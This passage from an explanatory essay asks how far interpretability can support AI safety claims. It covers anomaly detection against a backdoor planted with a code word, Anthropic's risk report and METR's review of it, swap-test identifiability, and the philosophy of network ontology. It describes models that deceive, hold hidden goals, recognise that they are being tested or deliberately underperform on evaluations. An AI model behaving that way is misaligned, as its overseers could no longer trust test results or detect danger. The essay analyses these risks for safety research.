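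The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, the team could not say what a particular score meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error implied about an autoencoder's uses. The team learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that autoencoder probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but they did not. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget things also went poorly. The team still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering what nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify how much it was investing in them.

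This programme aims to reduce risk without promising guarantees, and some researchers think it gives up too much. One critic of the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. The same critic argued that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning advanced by setting that goal aside and pursuing scores that were easier to measure. If interpretability does the same, it may produce many tools that pass their tests but little knowledge of why they pass.

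Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and want some of the field to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They also argue that a proxy task can test understanding directly, since a researcher who claims to know how a mechanism works can predict the result of a new intervention. But they acknowledge the risk of relying on such tasks, since a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a benchmark and fail on real strategic deception.

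For claims of absence, the choice between the programmes depends on how each would support the coverage premise. Proxy tasks can measure the catch rate that the formula above requires, but only for dangers resembling those in the test. Complete understanding would provide coverage even for dangers that nobody has imagined, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect such understanding soon for a large model. A developer deciding on a release now can use only the measured rates, and must allow for doubt about how far they apply beyond the test.

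### Looking for an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center's proposal for exposing a perfect fake of the diamond, tests whether a behaviour arises for its usual reason, so people don't have to list the possible dangers.

As an illustration, suppose a model approves a payment when its output y is above zero, and that

y = m + n

On a set of examples that people trust, m is positive whenever the paperwork is in order and n is always zero, so the usual explanation of an approval is that m is positive. Then a payment arrives for which m = 0 and n = 1. The output is the same as for an ordinary approval, but the usual explanation doesn't account for it, so the detector raises an alarm. It can do this even if nobody has a name for n or knows that n responds to a code word that a thief planted.

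A case that raises no alarm would be informative in a way that failing to find deception circuits is not, because the explanation would account for what the model did. People would still have to explain the normal causes of one behaviour well enough to notice when something else produces it, but they wouldn't need an inventory of everything harmful that a network might contain.

Even a true explanation can be too loose to show that a danger is absent. "y is positive because m + n is positive" describes the network correctly but fits both the theft and the honest approval. The explanation must therefore separate the causes that the network separates.

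The method also depends on the trusted examples. If n was already responsible for some approvals among them, the detector would treat it as a normal cause and accept it later. If n was a legitimate route for recurring payments that the examples omitted, the detector would raise false alarms. A larger set of examples would reduce false alarms but might be more likely to include approvals caused by n, because people would have more cases to vouch for.

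Four years after it was proposed, mechanistic anomaly detection does not appear to have become a standard safety tool. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on erasing concepts, editing knowledge, steering, monitoring and automated interpretability agents, but none on this method.

### What a rating of low risk rests on

Developers already have to judge whether their models are dangerous, and their arguments combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the possibility that its models are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive, as opposed to appearing only in certain contexts, is very unlikely. The claim has four supports:

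| Evidence | How likely it makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong | somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for the models in question | somewhat unlikely |
| An alignment assessment of the models themselves | unlikely |

Only the last of these comes from examining the finished models. The others concern how such models usually turn out and what could have gone wrong in making them. These other considerations lower p in the formula, while the assessment is meant to provide a clean result with a high s.

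Several lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Suppose two methods each catch 60% of dangerous models and never raise false alarms. If their misses are independent, both miss a dangerous model 16% of the time, and two clean results lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.7%. If they miss the same models, the second result adds nothing, and the probability stays at about 4.3%. Test awareness could cause such shared misses, since a model that notices it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, may pass many different tests for the same reason. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibilities that such awareness is more common than it believes and that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is harder to find, and more harmful, than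 expected.

The overall rating doesn't depend only on showing that the models are well aligned. Anthropic also argues that they are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harmful things without people noticing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if they tried. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how these parts interact. If there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail, the risk is

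0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the second number rises to 50%, the risk becomes 1.25%, or 25 times as high, even though the evidence about alignment is unchanged.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this part of the argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring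 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models, so their review is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's written argument than about what the models contain. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review shows that a careful outside reader could accept the low-risk rating without accepting that anyone had shown misalignment to be absent.

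An argument that limited capabilities make a model safe is easier to test than one about hidden aims, because evaluators can give the model hard tasks and see whether it succeeds. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it also assumes that the model has no hidden capabilities. A model that deliberately does badly on a test would look the same as one that can't do the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Better interpretability could help without a complete description if it could distinguish these two cases. But finding no sign of deliberate failure would again be only as reassuring as how often the tool detects it in models that do fail deliberately.

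## How much safety value survives if ontology depends on the observer?

All five uses would be simpler if exactly one description of a network were correct and researchers could find it. Barez and colleagues list it as an open problem whether they should expect one. Somebody who labels a feature a "borzoi detector" has made a choice, and several mechanisms may fit the same causal evidence. How much this matters for safety depends on how many descriptions a network allows, and there are three main views:

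- On the *permissive view*, any description of a network's inner workings is as good as any other.
- On the *pluralist view*, several incompatible descriptions can be correct, but the network rules most of them out.
- On the *single-ontology view*, exactly one description is correct, whether or not anyone can find it.

### Can a wall run a word processor?

A famous argument supports the permissive view. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program.

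Hilary Putnam had published a more explicit version in 1988. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock for four seconds. The rock's exact physical state is different each second, so we can call the four states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. The same method works for a run of any program, as long as the rock goes through enough different states.

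David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping covers only what actually happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened if, for example, it had started in B or received a different input. Putnam's mapping does not cover any physical state outside the four. Chalmers realised that requiring a mapping to cover these other cases was still too weak for very simple programs, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial could meet that condition for any program that takes no input. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each carried by a separate part of the system, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. A wall is extremely unlikely to meet this requirement for WordStar.

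Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall. His deeper claim was that computation would still be observer-relative, because physics deals with things like molecules and voltages, which become symbols only when somebody treats them as symbols. This could be true without making any safety tool less reliable. People decide where the border between two countries runs, but once they have drawn it, whether a lorry has crossed it is a matter of fact. Similarly, once researchers have defined a variable in terms of activations, the network determines how that variable behaves.

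### Any algorithm in any network

Interpretability researchers already use a test much like Chalmers's conditions. They assign each variable of an algorithm to a separate part of the activations, then run the swap test from the XOR experiments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that passing this test means very little if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex.

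They consider reversible maps that translate a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for each variable. To make a swap, researchers translate the activation, replace the coordinates for one variable, translate back and let the network finish. The theorem states that maps which pass every such swap exist for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as finite strings of text can.
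2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough room to carry out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm must solve the same task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right outputs.

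A simplified example shows how a map can do the work. Suppose a layer computes a single number h = 2a + b from two inputs, and the rest of the network returns 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5 and 0 otherwise. This is XOR again. One map reads h as a copy of the two inputs, and another reads it as "a or b" together with "a and b":

| h | Inputs (a, b) | Copying map: a, b | Logic map: "or", "and" | Output |
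|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | none | unused | 0, 1 | 0 |

Pasting the value of "and" from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives "or" = 0 and "and" = 1, a combination that no input produces. The logic map assigns this combination to h = 4, for which the network returns 0. The logic algorithm also returns 0, because it returns 1 only when "or" is 1 and "and" is 0. Other swaps that give this combination, such as pasting "or" from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1), work the same way. The remaining swaps lead to one of the first four rows, where the outputs also match. (If the result is "or" = 1 and "and" = 0, the map can return h = 1 or h = 2, and the network returns 1 for both.) The copying map also passes every swap, so the test can't distinguish between two algorithms that work differently.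 The logic map passes partly because it assigns a convenient meaning to an activation the network never produces.

Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily such maps can be found through training. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of these variables depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also got over 80% of swaps right in untrained networks with random weights.

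The language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Non-linear maps matched untrained Pythia models of every size tested to an algorithm for this task. The theorem doesn't cover that case, since an untrained model can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map improved roughly as the model did. However, the non-linear map got few swaps right when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

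That failure counts against the permissive view. A map that works only for familiar names is a worse description than one that also works for new names, at least for anyone who wants to predict what the network will do. Sutter and colleagues have shown that swap tests need an additional restriction on maps. One option is to require linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who choose different limits on complexity may accept different algorithms, which leaves plenty of room for pluralism.

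### Patterns with different errors

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a standard for which descriptions to take seriously. It counts a pattern as real if someone can use it to predict the data better than chance, with less information than a full record of the data would take.

One of Dennett's examples is a grid of dots that form black and white bars, with some of the dots flipped at random. Recording a grid of 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. It may be cheaper to describe the bars, which takes few bits, and then list the exceptions. If a share e of the dots is flipped, the list takes about 900 × H(e) bits, where

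H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This is about 73 bits with 1% of the dots flipped and about 730 with 25%, which still saves something. With 50% flipped it is 900, so the bars no longer help. Searle's wall fails the same standard, because writing down the mapping from molecules to WordStar would require recording the molecules' movements first, and the mapping wouldn't predict what they do next.

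Dennett also thought that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and both do well by betting on what they saw. He didn't think there had to be a further fact about which pattern was really there.

Suppose two researchers describe when a model refuses requests. One thinks it refuses requests that mention weapons, and the other thinks it refuses requests for step-by-step instructions. Each description makes the wrong prediction for a different 60 of 1,000 requests, so the two disagree on 120 and are both right about the other 880. A company that cares only about requests like the 880 can use either description, but one worried about the 120 has to investigate those further.

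### Concepts that observers share

Disagreement between descriptions would matter less if people could always translate one into another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They give the same probability to every combination of values, but may explain them with different *latents*, which are unobserved variables such as a temperature. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

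- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

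By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. This is because Bob's latent carries everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Alice's latent is something they have in common. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose X₁ consists of t and e₁, and X₂ consists of t and e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated noise. Then t is natural. If Alice uses the pair (t, e₁) instead, Bob might use (t, e₂), from which nobody can recover e₁. The theorem also holds approximately, so latents that nearly meet the conditions can be nearly translated.

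This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find human concepts in an AI system, but natural latents don't always exist. The two agents must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and on what they predict for both. An AI that knows a way to fool a camera that people don't know will predict the camera's pictures differently than they do, so the guarantee may fail in the hardest cases of eliciting latent knowledge. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob always encrypts the temperature with the same key, his record still determines the temperature, but a probe might never recover it.

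Whether different minds will come to use the same concepts is a separate question. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that meet the mediation condition. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar representations.

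A critic replied in 2026 that networks resemble each other because their training data reflects human choices and perception, and because they share many biases in how they learn. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and image models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, with cameras designed for the light that human eyes can see. Models trained on simulations of quantum systems might converge on quite different concepts. Even the physics of gases involves choices, since the usual definition of entropy groups microscopic states into cells whose size the theory doesn't fix.

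This criticism gives little reason to doubt that today's models share many concepts with people. But it implies that this overlap results from how developers train models, which they could change, and isn't guaranteed by the structure of the world.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue differently for a single correct explanation. They adapt another of Putnam's arguments, the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply the argument twice. First, a network's accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle unless its representations roughly matched things in the world, so the network must contain an explanation for researchers to find. Second, suppose a researcher's account predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that these activations represent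 what the account claims. It would be a miracle if the account didn't roughly match the network's own explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that this explanation is real and unique.

The argument works well against the permissive view, since an arbitrary description wouldn't predict new activations. It doesn't show that only one description is correct, because more than one can succeed. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes reproduce every activation exactly, and two different algorithms passed every swap test on the trained XOR network. Each dictionary succeeds because it captures something true about the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, and that steering or monitoring may need less precision than a guarantee of safety. One complete explanation could still underlie the rougher ones people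 use, but the argument doesn't show that the rougher ones must all fit together.

### When rival descriptions agree

Researchers can draw some conclusions without settling which view is right. We can call a conclusion *secure* if every description that passes a given set of tests implies it. A secure conclusion is true as long as at least one of those descriptions is correct, so researchers don't need to know which one. This criterion is an inference from research on identifiability, not an accepted standard for safety claims.

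The closest published idea comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They group explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish into *equivalence classes*. They call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value throughout each class and different values in different classes. Researchers who measure it learn which class they are dealing with, but not which explanation within that class is right.

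The single-number XOR network shows the difference between secure and insecure conclusions. Both maps pass every swap test, so both belong to the set. They agree that the output for (1, 1) is 0, and any description that disagreed would have failed the tests. But only the logic map has a variable for "a and b" at this layer. Suppose a means "this request is dangerous" and b means "nobody is watching". A company might argue that the model is safe because this layer never combines the two facts. That conclusion would follow from the copying map and contradict the logic map, and the swap tests couldn't settle which to believe. The tens of thousands of readings of the trained XOR network likewise agree on the output for all four inputs, but not on the steps in between.

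Adding a test can make more conclusions secure because it can only remove descriptions from the set, while allowing more complicated maps can make fewer secure because it can only add them. With no limit on maps, the set includes every algorithm for the task, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and little remains secure apart from the outputs on which all the algorithms agree. Whether a conclusion is secure therefore depends on which descriptions researchers consider. If they consider only linear features and the network stores something non-linearly, every description in the set may be wrong in the same way.

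A more practical objection is that nobody can search the whole set of descriptions of a language model. Even in the small XOR networks, the search had to skip the densest circuits. A researcher who finds that ten descriptions agree doesn't know what the others imply. There are three ways to respond, and they work for different kinds of conclusion.

A conclusion that only states a test result requires no search. If subtracting a vector raised misbehaviour in 100 scenarios, any description that implied otherwise has failed that test. The result covers only those scenarios.

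Sometimes a proof describes the whole set. Joshi and colleagues give the example of *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If certain assumptions hold, the autoencoder recovers the concepts that changed, but in an arbitrary order and at arbitrary scales. If the true strengths of two concepts are 4 and 0, one correct autoencoder might return 4 and 0 and another 0 and 12. In both cases exactly one concept is active, so that conclusion is reliable, but the strength of 12 means nothing by itself. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, however, the autoencoder can't separate them, and nobody knows in advance that a trained model meets the assumptions.

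Otherwise, researchers can try to build a description that passes every test but contradicts the conclusion. If they find one, the conclusion isn't secure. If they don't, the value of the result depends on how thoroughly they searched. Suppose 5% of the passing descriptions contradict the conclusion, and a researcher examines 20 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 20 contradicts it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 descriptions, the chance falls to about 5%.

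Real samples are less informative than this because they aren't random. Autoencoders that differ only in their seed share a penalty and training texts, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Agreement between methods with different assumptions, such as an autoencoder, a description based on neurons and a decomposition of the weights, would be better evidence. Even then, a description that is rare in the set could be the correct one. The objection is therefore very damaging to claims about everything inside a large model, but much less so to claims close to what people have tested.

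### The five uses under each view

The table shows what each view allows. The pluralist view also allows everything in the permissive column, and the single-ontology view also allows everything in the other two columns.

| Use | Permissive view | Pluralist view | Single-ontology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | changes in behaviour that people can check | evidence about why a model behaves as it does, where descriptions agree | a target for a powerful search, if people find the right concept |
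| Monitoring | detection on the kinds of input tested | a reason to expect detection on some new kinds | a best set of features to build on |
| Deception | a track record on confirmed lies | verdicts on some lies that nobody can confirm | a definite answer about what the model represents as true |
| Hidden goals | leads that behaviour can confirm | predictions on which rival accounts of the goal agree | the exact goal, even if it has no human name |
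| Absence of a danger | nothing beyond tested behaviour | dangers that every passing description excludes | any danger, if the description is complete |

Steering keeps its safety value even on the permissive view, because people can measure whether a vector makes a model refuse more often. Barez and colleagues point out that vectors made from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, but that is a practical problem on any view. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 need more than a measurable effect, since the company wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised tests. On the permissive view, there would be no fact about this. A pluralist can accept the conclusion if it holds under every good way of describing test recognition.

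Pluralism is a much bigger problem for the proposal to point an AI's search at one of its own concepts. In the refusal example, the two descriptions agreed on 880 of 1,000 requests. A strong search would tend to exploit cases like the 120 where they disagreed, so having several good descriptions of the target would do little to make the search safe.

**Monitoring** loses the least safety value, because it already depends on the observer: people decide what a monitor should catch. The permissive view would give no reason to expect a monitor to work on new kinds of input, but a company can test that without a theory. Pluralism might even help, because a company could run two monitors based on different descriptions and send the cases where they disagree to a person. In the refusal example, that person would review 120 of 1,000 requests, including every error that either description makes. Real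 monitors share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

On the permissive view, a deception detector would have only its record on confirmed lies to support it. On the pluralist view it can do more, provided that every description that passes the tests separates what the model represents as true from what it expects people to believe. If a description merges the two and still passes, the detector's verdict on a perfect fake isn't secure. Some questions about a model's beliefs may also have no answer, because on Dennett's account two good interpretations can differ over a borderline case without either being wrong. A safety team can accept that if the cases it cares about are clear.

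The single-ontology view implies that every case has an answer, but that only someone who has found the right description can get it. Natural latents could help people translate that description, as long as they and the model make the same predictions.

Behaviour can confirm or refute an auditor's lead about a hidden goal on any view of ontology, but the views differ on what a confirmed lead implies about untested cases. For Anthropic's model with the reward-model goal, the single-goal and separate-habits descriptions lead to different predictions about the five preferences that its training left out. Neither prediction is secure until an auditor tests at least some of those five.

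On the single-ontology view, there is a right answer even before the test, but people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people can't grasp even with a good explanation. They conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant, but have not yet offered an argument for this.

If ontology depends on the observer, interpretability loses the most value when it is used to show that a danger is absent. On the permissive view, the same network would have some descriptions with a deception circuit and others without one, so we would learn nothing about the network from the claim that it has no deception circuit. A pluralist can take the claim to mean that no passing description contains such a circuit, but nobody can search the whole set of passing descriptions. On the single-ontology view,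 researchers would have to check only one description, but it would have to be complete, and they have no way yet to tell when they have found it. So even if the single-ontology view is true, it does little to help a developer who has to decide today whether to release a model.

A developer can secure a narrower claim by describing the danger in terms of its effects. For example, the developer might report that none of 500 specified edits to the model's activations raised the sabotage rate above 1% on a fixed set of tasks. Every description of the model that passes those tests must agree with this result, whichever variables it uses. The claim doesn't extend to other edits or tasks, and a model that sabotages only in rare circumstances could satisfy it.
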